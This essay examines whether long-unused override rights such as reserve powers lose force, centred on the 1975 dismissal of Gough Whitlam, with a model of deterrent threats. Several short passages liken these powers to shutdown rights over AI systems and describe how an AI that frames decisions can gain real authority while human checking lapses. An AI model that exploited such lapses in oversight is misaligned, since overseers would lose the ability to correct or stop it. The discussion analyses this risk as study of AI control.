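# Dormant reserve powers and whether unused override rights lose their force

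## What a reserve power is, and three ways it can lose force

A reserve power is a legal power that a head of state may exercise without, or against, the advice of elected ministers. The term belongs mainly to parliamentary systems on the British model, where a monarch or governor-general appoints ministers, calls elections and signs bills into law, almost always as the prime minister asks. "Advice" in these systems is effectively an instruction, which the head of state may ignore only in the rare cases covered by reserve powers. Some of these powers have gone unused for decades, one of them in Britain for three centuries, and lawyers disagree about whether the oldest still exist.

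A reserve power is one kind of override right, which is any right to stop, reverse or replace a decision that normally belongs to someone else. For example, a minister who may overrule a central bank has an override right, and so does an authority that may order a company to switch off an AI system. The holder is whoever may use the right, and the governed party is the person, body or system whose decisions the holder can undo. Most holders hope never to use the right, which makes it hard to know whether they still could.

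### What the powers are for

The Australian Parliamentary Education Office's *What are reserve powers?* gives the usual list. A governor-general, who represents the Crown, may choose a prime minister when an election produces no clear result, may dismiss one who has lost the support of the lower house or broken the law, and may refuse a prime minister's request for an election. Lawyers call this last power refusing a dissolution, because an election begins when the head of state dissolves parliament. British lists usually add the power to refuse royal assent, the monarch's agreement that turns a bill into an Act.

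Australian governors-general have used their reserve powers only a handful of times. In 1909 William Humble Ward refused to call an election for a government that had lost its majority and instead asked Alfred Deakin to form a coalition. In 1975 Sir John Kerr dismissed Gough Whitlam. In Britain, a monarch last dismissed a prime minister in 1834 and last dissolved Parliament on their own initiative in 1835, according to *The royal prerogative and ministerial advice* (Torrance, 2023), a briefing for members of Parliament. Elizabeth II last personally chose a prime minister in 1963, though after wide consultation with the governing party.

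The standard reason for keeping such powers is that no set of rules can foresee every crisis, so someone must be able to act when the rules don't cover a situation or a politician disobeys them. The Centre for Constitutional Studies' *Governor General of Canada* (2017) gives the stock example of a prime minister who refuses to resign after the opposition wins a clear majority at an election. The prime minister clearly ought to go, but only the governor-general can force it. On this account, the powers are meant to be used rarely. Peter Russell, in *Discretion and the Reserve Powers of the Crown*, thought virtually all scholars would agree that a governor-general may reject a prime minister's advice only in the most exceptional circumstances.

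Blackburn (2023), in *The Formal Powers of the Royal Head of State*, rejects the argument from unforeseen crises and wants British lawyers to drop the phrase "reserve powers". He argues partly on democratic grounds that an elected or appointed head of state might fairly have some discretion, but a person who inherits the office for life should have none. He also argues that existing conventions and procedures already cover anything that could arise. He still accepts that the monarch must dismiss a prime minister who loses a vote of confidence and then neither resigns nor calls an election, since no British court can do so, but he thinks the monarch has no choice in the matter. His disagreement is therefore narrower than it first appears. His claim that the rules cover everything also looks too strong, because the monarch must still judge how many days of delay amount to a refusal to resign.

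Economists came to much the same problem through contracts. In his Nobel lecture, *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, Oliver Hart (2017) recalls that he and Sanford Grossman realised in 1983 that real contracts always leave things out, so the important question is who decides about those things. They called the right to decide the residual control right, and Hart developed the theory further with John Moore. Hart's example is a power plant that builds next to a coal mine and signs a long contract for coal. Ten years later, the coal's ash content turns out to matter, but the contract doesn't mention ash. The mine's owner may then dig the dirtier, cheaper coal and charge heavily for switching. If the power plant had bought the mine at the start, it could order the cleaner coal. On this view, owning an asset means having the right to decide whatever the contract does not settle. VoxEU recounts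 that Hart later moved away from the theory after Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole attacked its foundations, but they disagreed about how well it explains why firms exist, and the definition is useful either way.

An override right over an AI system fits the definition closely. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) treats the reward function, the rule that scores an AI system's behaviour during training, as a contract that designers can never finish writing. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes will ignore a vase in its path, because nobody thought to include vases in the reward function. Someone then needs the right to step in, and the bluntest form of that right is a shutdown right, which halts or withdraws the system. Companies now claim such rights in public. Microsoft's draft code of conduct for its own models aims to keep humans in meaningful control,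 as *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) reported in September.

Who holds the right can be less obvious with software than with a coal mine. *Delegation Rights* (2026) points out that when a person lets an AI agent act through their online account, the account belongs to them, but the platform may still decide whether a machine is allowed to operate it.

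### Conventions, and the veto nobody uses

Most limits on a reserve power are constitutional conventions rather than law in the ordinary sense. A convention is a rule of political conduct that officials treat as binding although courts do not directly enforce it. For example, the monarch by convention appoints as prime minister whoever commands a majority in the House of Commons, but could legally appoint anyone.

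Royal assent shows how far a convention can restrict a legal power. The monarch still has the right to refuse a bill, according to the UK Parliament's *Royal Assent* glossary entry, but the last refusal was in March 1708, when Queen Anne withheld assent from a bill to revive the Scottish militia. (Many official documents give the year as 1707, because the English calendar then began the new year on 25 March.) Even this was a weak example of an override. A historical article in The Globalist argues that Parliament had changed its mind about the militia and that Anne's refusal carried out its wishes. If so, the last time a monarch used the veto to defeat Parliament was before 1708.

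The constitutional scholar Ivor Jennings proposed three questions for deciding whether a habit has become a convention: what the precedents are, whether the people involved believed a rule bound them, and whether the rule has a reason. James Bowden applied these questions to royal assent in Parliamentum's *No Discretion* (2011). The precedents cover three hundred years. Officials believed the rule bound them. A Canadian government order of 1882 described the veto as "obsolete and practically non-existent", and the British prime minister Herbert Asquith called it "literally as dead as Queen Anne" in 1910. The reason for the rule is that ministers answer to the elected house, and a veto would let the Crown defeat that house on its own authority. Bowden concluded that the veto no longer exists.

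That last step is open to doubt, because Jennings's questions test only for a convention against using a power, not for whether the power has disappeared. Anne Twomey, whose work on reserve powers Torrance cites throughout, thinks a discretion to refuse assent may survive, but only to protect fundamental constitutional principles where the courts could not. The habit at Westminster also did not bind everyone who had inherited the same power. According to the Parliament of Australia's *Curiously ill-defined*, lieutenant-governors in the Canadian provinces refused assent to 27 bills after 1867. The last refusal was in Prince Edward Island in 1945, over prohibition, more than sixty years after the government in Ottawa had pronounced the Crown's veto obsolete.

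### Legal force, political usability and practical capacity

Arguments about whether an old power is "dead" often go wrong because the word can mean a loss of legal force, political usability or practical capacity, and a power can lose one of these without losing the others. A power has legal force if a court would treat its use as valid. It has political usability if its holder could use it and withstand the reaction without having the decision reversed. It has practical capacity if the people, equipment and fallbacks needed to carry it out still work.

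Canada's constitution contains a power that has a good legal basis but is almost unusable politically. Section 55 says that the governor general may withhold assent "according to his Discretion". Bowden regards the section as a dead letter, but Peter Hogg, who wrote a standard textbook on Canadian constitutional law, held more cautiously that the text confers the power and a convention forbids its use. Even if Hogg is right and a court would uphold a refusal, few governors general would try it, because it would set off what Bowden expected to be the worst constitutional crisis since 1688, and the prime minister could ask the monarch to dismiss them.

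The British monarch's power to refuse an election is a less extreme and perhaps more instructive case. In 1950 the King's private secretary, writing to *The Times* under a false name, set out the conditions for a refusal: the existing Parliament could still do its work, an election would damage the economy, and another prime minister could govern with a majority. By the 1990s Vernon Bogdanor, a leading authority on the monarchy, would allow a refusal only where the request was an affront to democratic rights. In 2022 officials feared that Boris Johnson might ask for an election to avoid being forced out. According to reports collected by Torrance, the plan was for the Queen to be unable to come to the phone. Her advisers seem to have believed that she could delay, but that an open refusal would be too damaging.

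The holder of a reserve power may expect to suffer harm from using it, ranging from lost legitimacy to interrupted services. For the monarchy, the harm could be very large. Blackburn warns that a king who used the prerogative against one of the major parties would risk forced abdication or the end of the monarchy.

Practical capacity can also exist without legal force. In 2019 Johnson advised the Queen to prorogue Parliament (end its session) for five weeks. Prorogation is an ordinary prerogative power, exercised on advice. The Privy Council met, the Queen made the order, and Parliament closed. The Supreme Court then held that the advice had been unlawful and the order therefore "null and of no effect".

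Hart's coal mine illustrates the opposite case, in which the holder has a sound legal right but cannot carry it out. Suppose the power plant buys the mine, but only the existing manager knows how to run it. The plant can legally order cleaner coal and dismiss the manager for refusing, but dismissal would stop the mine. The manager can therefore demand an enormous raise for obeying. The purchase has gained the plant very little, because the value of a right to replace someone depends on who is available to replace them.

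In 1997, Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguished formal authority, the right to put one's choice into effect, from real authority, the capacity to do so. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, writing about AI, point out that subordinates who expect a well-informed boss to overrule them have less reason to find things out for themselves. A boss may therefore do better by staying ignorant, which makes a promise not to interfere believable. The holder of a reserve power may likewise have good reasons to let its own capacity to intervene weaken. The same trade-off could arise with a highly strategic AI system, though Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call this part of their analysis speculative.

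With the AI tools now in use, the loss of capacity seems to come more from inattention than from strategy. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) argues that a system which chooses the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority while managers keep the formal right to sign off. A study reviewed in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) offers some direct evidence. Experienced programmers supervising coding agents took an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. These are sensible ways to save time, and the programmers can still stop the agent, but checking less makes them less likely to know when they should.

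### Two intuitions about disuse

One common view is that a power is lost if it goes unused. During the crisis over Irish Home Rule before the First World War, *The Times* declared that the monarch's personal power to dissolve Parliament had become "atrophied by disuse". American lawyers argue about the same idea. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The Two Edges of Tradition* sums it up as "use it or lose it" while attacking a Supreme Court decision that relied on historical practice to decide how far a presidential power extends.

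The other view is that an override works best when nobody needs to use it. Lord Armstrong, once Britain's most senior civil servant, told a parliamentary committee in 2011 that the "very existence" of the power to dismiss a prime minister should ensure that no monarch ever has to use it. Prime ministers know that the monarch could remove them, so they leave when they have lost. If that is correct, the power has been working throughout the nearly two centuries without a dismissal.

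Both views predict that a power will go unused for a long time, so disuse is not evidence for either. A power can go unused because it works perfectly as a threat or because everyone has stopped believing in it. Each view may well be right about something different. A prime minister may go on respecting a power of dismissal for two hundred years, but a control room that nobody has staffed for two years is probably not ready, whatever the governed party believes.

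The evidence has to come instead from how governed parties behave as they approach the limit, and from what happens on the rare occasions when a holder acts. Holders tend to act when they expect to win, so occasions when a holder had grounds to act but held back matter as much as the famous interventions. Among override rights whose use has similar drawbacks for the holder, does a longer gap since the last use make the holder less likely to act when the occasion arises, and make the attempt more likely to fail in court, in politics or in execution? If a power loses force through disuse, the answer should be yes, and governed parties should grow bolder as the years pass. If disuse is harmless, they should stay within the limit, and an override after fifty years of disuse should work about as well as one after five.

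## The dismissal of the Australian government in 1975

On 11 November 1975 Sir John Kerr, the governor-general of Australia, dismissed Gough Whitlam, a prime minister who still had a majority in the lower house. According to the Museum of Australian Democracy's *Could the 1975 dismissal happen elsewhere?*, no governor-general had dismissed a federal government since federation in 1901, and none has done so again. During the crisis, lawyers and politicians argued about whether the power still existed after going unused for so long, and much of what they wrote is now public.

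### A budget the Senate would not pass

The dispute was about supply, the money parliament must approve before a government can pay its staff and bills. In Australia the party with a majority in the House of Representatives governs. The Senate, which is also elected, cannot amend money bills but can reject them. In 1975 a coalition of the Liberal and National Country parties, led by Malcolm Fraser, controlled the Senate, and Fraser wanted an early election.

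The Senate's power over supply was also dormant. Sir Morrice James, the British High Commissioner in Canberra, reported in *Despatch, James to Callaghan* (1975) that oppositions had about 20 chances to use it in the federation's first 72 years and never did. In April 1974 the coalition threatened to use it, and Whitlam called an election, which he won without gaining control of the Senate. Two Labor Senate seats then fell vacant, and the governments of New South Wales and Queensland broke convention by filling them with people from outside the party. In October 1975 a newspaper showed that a minister had kept negotiating an overseas loan after losing his authority to do so, and had misled the House about it. On 16 October the Senate deferred the budget bills, and the coalition refused to pass them until Whitlam agreed to an election for the House.

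Whitlam could call that election, resign or hold out. Holding out looked reasonable for much of the month. The polls moved sharply towards the government, one Liberal senator announced he would not vote against supply, and three or four others seemed to be wavering. Fraser offered to pass the budget if Whitlam would hold a House election by the middle of 1976, alongside the half-Senate election due by then. Whitlam called the offer blackmail. He planned instead to call the half-Senate election early, which might have given Labor temporary control of the Senate. If the money ran out, he planned to pay public servants through an arrangement with the banks.

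Kerr could wait, warn Whitlam, or dismiss him. The government had enough money for another two or three weeks, but an election before Christmas required an earlier decision. The last practical date for one was 13 December, and officials needed instructions by Wednesday 12 November to meet it. James suggested that Kerr may have acted when he did because he believed that missing that date would delay an election until the summer holidays ended in February.

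### Had the power lapsed?

Bob Ellicott, a Liberal frontbencher and former Solicitor-General, argued for a swift dismissal in a statement on the day of the deferral. He repeated the case three days later in a television interview, published as *Bob Ellicott Says Governor-General Has Power To Dismiss Whitlam* (1975). Ellicott thought that a governor-general had the power, and sometimes the duty, to dismiss ministers. Kerr did not accept that he had to act at once, and asked the government's law officers for their opinion.

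On 6 November the Attorney-General, Kep Enderby, brought Kerr a draft by the Solicitor-General, Sir Maurice Byers, with Byers's signature crossed out. Kerr described it two weeks later in a letter to the Queen's private secretary, which the Australian Monarchist League has published as *Letter from Sir John Kerr dated 20th November 1975*. By his account, the draft conceded that the Crown had a reserve power. But because the Crown had so rarely used it, the draft found "grave doubt" that it still existed for a forced dissolution, meaning an election that the prime minister does not want. Enderby went further and told Kerr that he did not believe the reserve powers existed at all.

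Historians still disagree about what Byers meant. In *A calculated plot, an ambush, a coup* (Pearls and Irritations, 2025), Whitlam's biographer Jenny Hocking reads the draft as doubting that the reserve powers in general still existed. Twomey argues in *Sir Maurice Byers Lecture 2020* (Bar News, 2020) that Byers accepted the power and denied only that Kerr had a duty to use it. Byers's later conduct supports Twomey. When the *Financial Review* reported that he had denied the power, he wrote to the press to correct it, and in 1983 he advised that Kerr had held the power to dismiss Whitlam. But the draft did raise disuse as a reason for doubt, on what Twomey thinks was poor evidence.

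How long the power had gone unused depends on what counts as a use. Byers took the last British case to be 1783, although 1834 is the more usual date. Australian federal politics had no earlier case, but the states had a much more recent one. In 1932 Sir Philip Game, the governor of New South Wales, dismissed the Labor premier Jack Lang, whose instructions to officials about federal money Game believed to be illegal. This was the obvious precedent because Lang was a head of government with a majority in his lower house. Sir Isaac Isaacs, then governor-general and formerly a High Court judge, wrote to the King to explain why the dismissal was constitutionally correct.

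Byers did not mention, and perhaps did not know of, later cases in the state of Victoria. Twomey found that politicians there had blocked supply at least nine times to force an election. In 1945 the governor refused to let a government without supply carry on and required the premier's resignation. In 1952 the upper house blocked supply, and the governor again forced a premier out. Both premiers formally resigned, and neither case was in the books Byers relied on, the main ones dating from 1936 and 1941. By this count, the last comparable use was 23 years before 1975 rather than nearly two centuries before.

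This is a reason to be cautious about arguments from disuse, because a reserve power can look much more dormant than it is. Heads of state usually exercise these powers in private, and a prime minister about to lose office often prefers to resign. The Victorian cases are not exact parallels, since a forced resignation is not quite a dismissal and a state governor is not a governor-general, but they involved the same kind of dispute over supply.

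Kerr had also gained practice in dismissing ministers earlier in 1975, when he removed Clyde Cameron and Jim Cairns under the section of the constitution that he later used against Whitlam. He acted on Whitlam's advice, so these dismissals were not uses of a reserve power. But in Cameron's case, Whitlam also advised him that he did not have to give the minister a hearing and that the courts could not review the decision. Twomey points out that this advice suited Kerr very well when he later dismissed Whitlam.

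Sir Garfield Barwick, the Chief Justice, gave the strongest argument that the power survived. He was a former Liberal minister and Ellicott's cousin, and Whitlam had told Kerr not to consult him. In his letter of 10 November, reprinted as *Sir Garfield Barwick’s Advice To Sir John Kerr* (1975), Barwick argued from the structure of the constitution and did not discuss disuse. He reasoned that both houses are elected and the Senate may refuse money bills, so a prime minister who cannot get supply from both must resign or advise a general election, just as a British prime minister must after losing the confidence of the House of Commons. If he will do neither, the governor-general may withdraw his commission. On this reasoning, the power follows from the prime minister's duty, so it doesn't matter when it was last used. Whitlam denied that he had such a duty because he held that only the lower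 house could make or unmake a government. Barwick mostly asserted the opposite rather than arguing for it.

Fraser made a different argument from disuse. In his last talk with Kerr before the dismissal, he said that the final moment for using the power was approaching, and that if Kerr let it pass the power would be "destroyed forever". He added that he would feel obliged to say so in public. Kerr took this as a warning with "an element of threat about it". Fraser had an obvious interest in making this argument, but it has some logic. If a governor-general had done nothing while a government tried to carry on without supply, later prime ministers could have cited that as a precedent.

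No court ever ruled on the dismissal, but there is good evidence that the power had legal force. Officials carried out Kerr's orders, and the government's own Solicitor-General later accepted that the power existed. James noted that Whitlam, in his first reaction, called the dismissal unconstitutional but did not call it illegal. Steketee (2020) sharply criticises Kerr in *I think you are playing the ‘Vice-Regal’ hand with skill and wisdom* but still describes the existence of the power as generally accepted. The argument is now about whether Kerr should have used it.

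### What the Queen's private secretary wrote

During his term Kerr and Buckingham Palace exchanged 212 letters, mostly between him and the Queen's private secretary, Sir Martin Charteris. The National Archives of Australia released these "palace letters" in July 2020, after Hocking sued for them. Charteris's letter of 4 November 1975 is the most important for the question of disuse. *The Governor-General's periodic confidential reports to the Queen*, the archives' summary of the correspondence, describes it as a reply to a letter of late October in which Kerr had reported that he was under pressure to act.

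In the key passage quoted by Steketee, Charteris observed that when the Crown has not used its powers to dissolve parliament, or to refuse a dissolution, for many years, people often argue that the powers no longer exist. He thought that they did exist and that their existence, even without use, "affects the situation and the way people think and act". He added, "This is the value of them." He considered using them a heavy responsibility, and said a governor-general should do so "only at the very end when there is demonstrably no other course".

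Charteris named the powers over dissolution but not the power to dismiss, though in this crisis dissolution depended on dismissal, since Kerr needed a prime minister who would advise an election. Charteris wrote two days before Enderby delivered the Byers draft, so he cannot have been replying to it. In the same week he told Kerr that people recognised the governor-general's powers and that Kerr would clearly use them only in the last resort and for constitutional reasons, according to InDaily's *Kerr told Queen about potential for Whitlam dismissal* (2020).

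Hocking reads the letters as encouragement, arguing in *The question avoided by Kerr and the Palace* (Pearls and Irritations, 2020) that the Palace discussed the dismissal of an elected government with Kerr, without his prime minister's knowledge, and helped him towards it. In September Charteris had recommended the work of Eugene Forsey, a Canadian scholar and firm believer in the reserve powers. Hocking notes that Forsey knew so little about Australia that he could find no provision for a half-Senate election in its constitution. The letters barely discuss such an election, although Whitlam had announced that he planned to call one. She also faults Kerr for not telling the Palace about the law officers' draft before he acted, and Charteris for never asking what the prime minister had to say.

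Twomey (2020), in *Myths of the palace plot to sack Whitlam debunked*, reads the same letters as an effort to hold Kerr back. Twomey argues that critics of the 4 November passage have missed its point, because Charteris was describing powers that moderate politicians so that nobody needs to use them. The principle he took from Forsey was that a governor-general may properly grant an election to a prime minister who has lost supply, which is very different from dismissing one who has not asked for an election. The Palace also had little to gain from the dismissal of a Labor government, since it would help republicans. Twomey adds that in 1977 Charteris and Sir Paul Hasluck, Kerr's predecessor, agreed that there would never have been a crisis if Kerr had won Whitlam's confidence early on.

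Twomey's account of what Charteris meant is more convincing than Hocking's. Charteris's letter sets a very strict test for using the reserve powers, and nothing in it suggests that Kerr had met it. But Hocking could be wrong about Charteris's intentions and still be right about the letter's effect. Kerr was worried and cared a great deal about the Queen's opinion, and Charteris, her private secretary, had just told him that he was handling things with "skill and wisdom". David Solomon, a former press secretary to Whitlam, argues in Pearls and Irritations' *The Palace Letters show that the Palace effectively encouraged John Kerr* (2020) that the letters made Kerr more determined and persuaded him to give no warning. He thinks they did nothing to persuade Kerr that the power existed, because Kerr was already sure. Kerr had been a law student in Sydney when Game dismissed Lang, and he knew the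 standard study of the reserve powers by Evatt, his mentor. If Solomon is right, the letters had more effect on whether Kerr felt able to use the power than on his view of the law.

Charteris's claim that an unused power changes conduct is only half true of 1975. People did think about the power. The *Canberra Times* raised the possibility of dismissal in July. By September, articles drawing on Whitlam's advisers described a scenario in which Kerr would turn to Fraser, Fraser would have to decline because he lacked a majority in the House, and Kerr would then tell him to pass the budget. Geoffrey Sawer, a law professor, recognised at the time that this was mistaken, because Fraser could take office simply to advise an election. Whitlam also told Kerr that a dismissal would not work, because Fraser would be unable to get supply either.

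Whitlam had thus considered the power and concluded that Kerr would not or could not use it. He said the only way to get an election was for Kerr "to do a Sir Philip Game". Kerr heard this as a reminder of how hated such a governor would be. The possibility of dismissal probably helped the opposition to hold firm. Steketee believes Kerr left Fraser confident enough to keep blocking the budget while members of Fraser's own party urged him to give in. An unused override right can influence everyone who might gain from its use, as well as those subject to it. Here it seems to have made a compromise less likely.

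### The race to the Palace

The prime minister could have Kerr removed too, because a governor-general holds office at the monarch's pleasure and the monarch acts on the prime minister's advice. In September Kerr told Prince Charles that he feared Whitlam might ask for his removal, and word reached the Palace. Charteris replied on 2 October, in a letter that the Australian Monarchist League has published as *Letter from the Palace*. He wrote that the Queen would take such a request "most unkindly" and that there would be "considerable comings and goings", but that in the end she would have "no option but to follow the advice of her Prime Minister".

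Kerr had reasons to take seriously the danger that Whitlam would have him removed first. Whitlam joked before a state banquet that the outcome might depend on which of them acted first. Geoffrey Yeend, a senior official in the prime minister's department, raised the prospect of a "race to the palace". Kerr told him "I do not have to go to the palace", and then regretted having said so much. In October, after Sir Colin Hannah, the governor of Queensland, had accused the government of "fumbling ineptitude", Whitlam had the Queen withdraw Hannah's standing commission to act in Kerr's absence. As Twomey observed in The Conversation, Kerr could see from this that Whitlam would not hesitate.

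Kerr therefore did not warn Whitlam. In his letter of 20 November, he explained that if he had given Whitlam 24 hours to choose between an election and dismissal, Whitlam might have used the time to demand Kerr's removal. Then either each man would have been trying to dismiss the other, with the Queen caught between them, or a new governor-general with no knowledge of the crisis would have had to deal with Whitlam. Kerr thought he could keep the power usable only by hiding his readiness to use it. But a threat can deter only someone who hears and believes it, so Kerr gave up whatever deterrent value the power had, and Whitlam went on believing he was safe.

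Sir Anthony Mason, a High Court judge and a friend of Kerr's, says he told Kerr that fairness required him to offer Whitlam an election before dismissing him. Mason's 2012 statement, published as *Mason Disputes Details But Largely Confirms Kerr’s Account Of Their Discussions*, describes conversations that began in August 1975, when he recalls first making this point. He says he repeated it on 9 November, when Kerr said he would simply hand over a letter of dismissal, and warned that people would call Kerr deceptive if he didn't offer an election first. Mason still agreed to draft a letter of dismissal that evening.

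The only evidence that Mason advised Kerr to warn Whitlam is Mason's own account, given 37 years after the event. Hocking doubts it in *Why Didn't They Warn Whitlam?* because Mason had approved Barwick's advice, which does not mention a warning. *Anthony Mason's legacy* (Pearls and Irritations, 2026) adds that Kerr never recorded the suggestion. Neither objection is conclusive. Barwick was answering a question about legal authority, and Mason could have agreed with him while still thinking a warning fair. Kerr also had little reason to record advice he had ignored.

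Whoever is right about the conversation, the proposal would have taken minutes rather than a day, because Kerr could have offered the choice in his study with the letter on the desk. Twomey's later research suggests that he would have won any race between him and the prime minister to remove the other. In Tuvalu in 2013, the prime minister advised the Queen to dismiss the governor-general, who then dismissed the prime minister. Twomey explains in *Harry Evans and 1975* that a dismissal by the governor-general takes effect at once, while the Palace asks for documents and delays, then ignores the advice of someone who is no longer prime minister. Kerr knew that he could act immediately, but he said he feared what a contest would do to the monarchy, and even a contest he won would have harmed it.

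The Lang case shows how much the holder's own security matters. Game warned Lang before dismissing him, and according to a Leski Auctions catalogue entry, this gave Lang a chance to seek Game's removal, which he didn't take. But Lang was in a weaker position than Whitlam. Until 1986 the Crown acted on the advice of British ministers in matters concerning the states, so a premier who wanted a governor removed would have had to persuade London. The case gave Kerr confidence in his legal power, but his office was less protected against removal than Game's, and he believed he could not risk a similar warning.

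### The afternoon of 11 November

On the morning of 11 November, Whitlam and Fraser met and failed to agree. Whitlam then telephoned Kerr for an appointment to request the half-Senate election. Fraser later said Kerr had telephoned him the same morning to ask whether, as prime minister, he would pass the budget, call an election for both houses and start no new policies. Kerr denied this. At about one o'clock, Kerr dismissed Whitlam before Whitlam could make his request. Fraser was waiting in another room, and Kerr appointed him caretaker prime minister once Whitlam had gone.

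Dismissing Whitlam was legally easy, but the plan could still have failed. Kerr needed the Senate to pass the budget before he dissolved parliament, or he would cause the shortage of money he wanted to prevent. Labor senators could have delayed the bills. Harry Evans, then a young Senate official, thought this risk so obvious that he bet a colleague Kerr would never dismiss Whitlam. After the dismissal, Whitlam went home for lunch and told his advisers what had happened. Hocking and Harvey, in *The Second Dismissal*, report that none of them thought to tell Labor's leaders in the Senate. The Senate passed the bills soon after two o'clock, with most senators on both sides unaware that the government had changed.

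The House then voted no confidence in Fraser by a majority of ten and asked Kerr to call on Whitlam to form a government. Kerr telephoned Mason, who told him that the vote was irrelevant because Fraser was only a caretaker. Byers advised, through a colleague, that Kerr could finish what he had begun. Kerr made the Speaker wait until after 4.30 to deliver the House's resolution, and by then Kerr had signed the order dissolving parliament. Kerr's official secretary was on the way to read it out as the Speaker's car arrived.

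Hocking and Harvey call this a second dismissal, and argue that Whitlam was entitled to return to office because he now had both supply and the confidence of the House. Twomey argues that Kerr broke no convention, because a prime minister who loses a vote of confidence may resign or obtain an election, and Fraser obtained one. But she accepts that Kerr could have reinstated Whitlam. There is a precedent in the Victorian crisis of 1952, when the governor appointed a new premier, who passed the budget and lost the confidence of the lower house. The governor then reinstated the old premier on condition that he call an election. Kerr's stated grounds for the dismissal had largely disappeared by mid-afternoon, except for his belief that voters should settle the matter before Christmas.

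Twomey thinks that if Labor's senators had known about the dismissal, Kerr could have ended up resigning or losing his job, with Whitlam back in office. She and Evans both concluded that neither man had fully worked out what would happen in parliament after the dismissal. Because the power had gone unused for so long at the federal level, nobody had a procedure for the day, and the outcome depended on who heard the news first.

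On 13 December the coalition won 91 seats in the House to Labor's 36, and a majority in the Senate. The result protected Kerr's decision from reversal but is weak evidence that voters approved of it. The coalition had been well ahead in the polls before the crisis, and it campaigned on inflation and unemployment. James calculated that it needed a swing of only one per cent to win. He also reported polls in which a substantial majority disapproved of blocking supply, but an equally large majority opposed removing the Senate's power to do so.

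### What it cost Kerr, and whether anyone would do it again

Within days of the dismissal, someone had sent letter bombs, and Whitlam's supporters treated Kerr as a traitor for years. At first the Palace urged him to stay, since resignation would look like an admission of error. By 1977, after he had appeared drunk in public, it wanted him to leave. Jules Léger, then governor-general of Canada, recorded the Queen telling him that the Palace had intervened to persuade Kerr to resign. Hocking found Léger's notes and described them in *Whitlam dismissal secrets unearthed from the archives of the Canadian governor-general*. The notes also record Kerr saying in 1979 that the Queen had approved of what he did, though he said this four years after the dismissal and badly wanted it to be true. Kerr left office in December 1977 and had trouble finding another post.

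Léger compared a governor-general who intervenes to a bee, which "can sting only once and then dies". Nine days after the dismissal, James had suggested that Kerr, by using the power once, might have made it unusable in future. Prime ministers would make sure never to face another independent governor-general by appointing nonentities or political allies. If Léger was right, each governor-general can still use the power once, though doing so ends their career, whereas on James's view one use disables it for everyone who follows.

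The law barely changed. The 1977 referendum required states to fill a vacant Senate seat with someone from the same party, which removed one cause of the crisis. A Labor Party committee recommended curbing the governor-general's powers that year, but the dismissal power survived, as did the Senate's power over supply and the prime minister's ability to have a governor-general removed. A writer in The Spectator Australia suspects that Kerr's critics never tried to abolish the dismissal power because a failed referendum would strengthen it, and that they attack his character instead to frighten his successors. The Monash Lens article *Whitlam dismissal 50 years on* (2025) describes one proposal, the Australian Republic Movement's 2022 model, which would stop a head of state from dismissing a prime minister who has the confidence of the lower house.

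James's forecast about appointments did not hold for Kerr's successor, though Fraser was not the kind of prime minister James had in mind. Fraser chose Zelman Cowen, a widely respected figure. In *A repeat of Whitlam’s 1975 sacking is unlikely but not impossible*, Grattan (2025) thinks the events "inoculated" the system against a repeat. That is plausible but hard to check, because no Senate has since pushed a government to the same point. Part of the effect may be that senators and prime ministers behave differently, rather than that governors-general are more reluctant to dismiss a government.

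A better test came in Queensland in 1987, when the premier, Sir Joh Bjelke-Petersen, lost the support of his own party and tried to stay on. Twomey reports that the governor would not dismiss him without a vote of no confidence in parliament, but warned him that he might not be reappointed if he resigned in the hope of it. The governor was willing to threaten to use one reserve power while holding back from another. A single case can't show that 1975 made him cautious, and he also had a good constitutional reason to be.

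Official opinion of Kerr's conduct hardened around the fiftieth anniversary in November 2025. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the dismissal "a calculated plot". The governor-general, Sam Mostyn, said of Kerr's failure to warn Whitlam, "I would not act in that way." But she did not disown the power itself. Region (2025) quotes her as saying that the reserve powers exist "in the interest of stability", and reports that she agreed another dismissal was highly unlikely but would not rule it out.

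The political damage from using the power is therefore easier to see than its cause. Grattan recalls that many observers outside the two parties condemned Kerr on the grounds that he acted too early and deceived the prime minister. A governor-general who waited until the money ran out and gave a clear warning might face much less anger. Mostyn's remarks point towards that kind of conduct. But a prime minister who can count on a warning can use the time to call the Palace, and the monarch would have to follow the prime minister's advice in the end.

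## How a power can work without being used

Charteris told Kerr that the Crown's powers are valuable because they affect how people behave even when nobody uses them. A small model of threats shows when that should be true. It also distinguishes a long period in which nobody challenges a power from a challenge that the holder lets pass, which arguments about disuse tend to conflate.

### The threat in symbols

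Take any line that the governed party must not cross, such as carrying on in government without a budget. Crossing the line brings the governed party a gain, b. If the holder responds with an override, the governed party suffers a loss, L, which is bigger than b. The governed party can't be sure what the holder will do, so it forms an estimate, p, of the probability that the holder will act. On average it expects crossing to bring b and to cost p times L. It therefore holds back when

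pL ≥ b

which is the same as saying that p is at least b/L. For a popular prime minister with years left in office, L is large and b/L may be tiny, so even a faint chance of dismissal is enough. A prime minister who expects to lose office within weeks has little left to lose, and only a near-certain override will work.

The holder has to decide only after a crossing. Letting it stand does some harm, H, and using the power has a downside, c. The holder acts only when H is greater than c, so any crossing that does less harm than c will go unanswered, however much the holder objects to it. A governed party with a good idea of c can advance in small steps, none of them worth an override by itself.

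Usually, though, the governed party doesn't know how the holder weighs H against c. Suppose that half of all holders are resolute and answer a crossing with probability 0.9, while the other half are reluctant and answer with probability 0.2. Nobody can tell them apart in advance. Then

p = (0.5 × 0.9) + (0.5 × 0.2) = 0.55

With b/L at 0.4, the governed party holds back.

Suppose that someone crosses the line anyway, either by misjudging the holder or because the gain is unusually large, and the holder does nothing. A resolute holder ignores one crossing in ten, and a reluctant one ignores eight in ten. The chance that this holder is resolute therefore falls from one in two to one in nine, and p falls to about 0.28. Because that is below 0.4, an ordinary gain now makes crossing worthwhile. If the holder ignores a second crossing, p falls to about 0.21. It can never go below 0.2 in this example,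 because even a reluctant holder acts two times in ten, so a governed party with a b/L of 0.15 would still hold back.

The same arithmetic gives the results of some other histories, again with b/L at 0.4:

| What has happened so far | Chance that the holder is resolute | p | Does the governed party hold back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No crossings, for any number of years | 50% | 0.55 | Yes |
| One override | 82% | 0.77 | Yes |
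| One tolerated crossing | 11% | 0.28 | No |
| Two tolerated crossings | 2% | 0.21 | No |
| One tolerated crossing, then one override | 36% | 0.45 | Yes |
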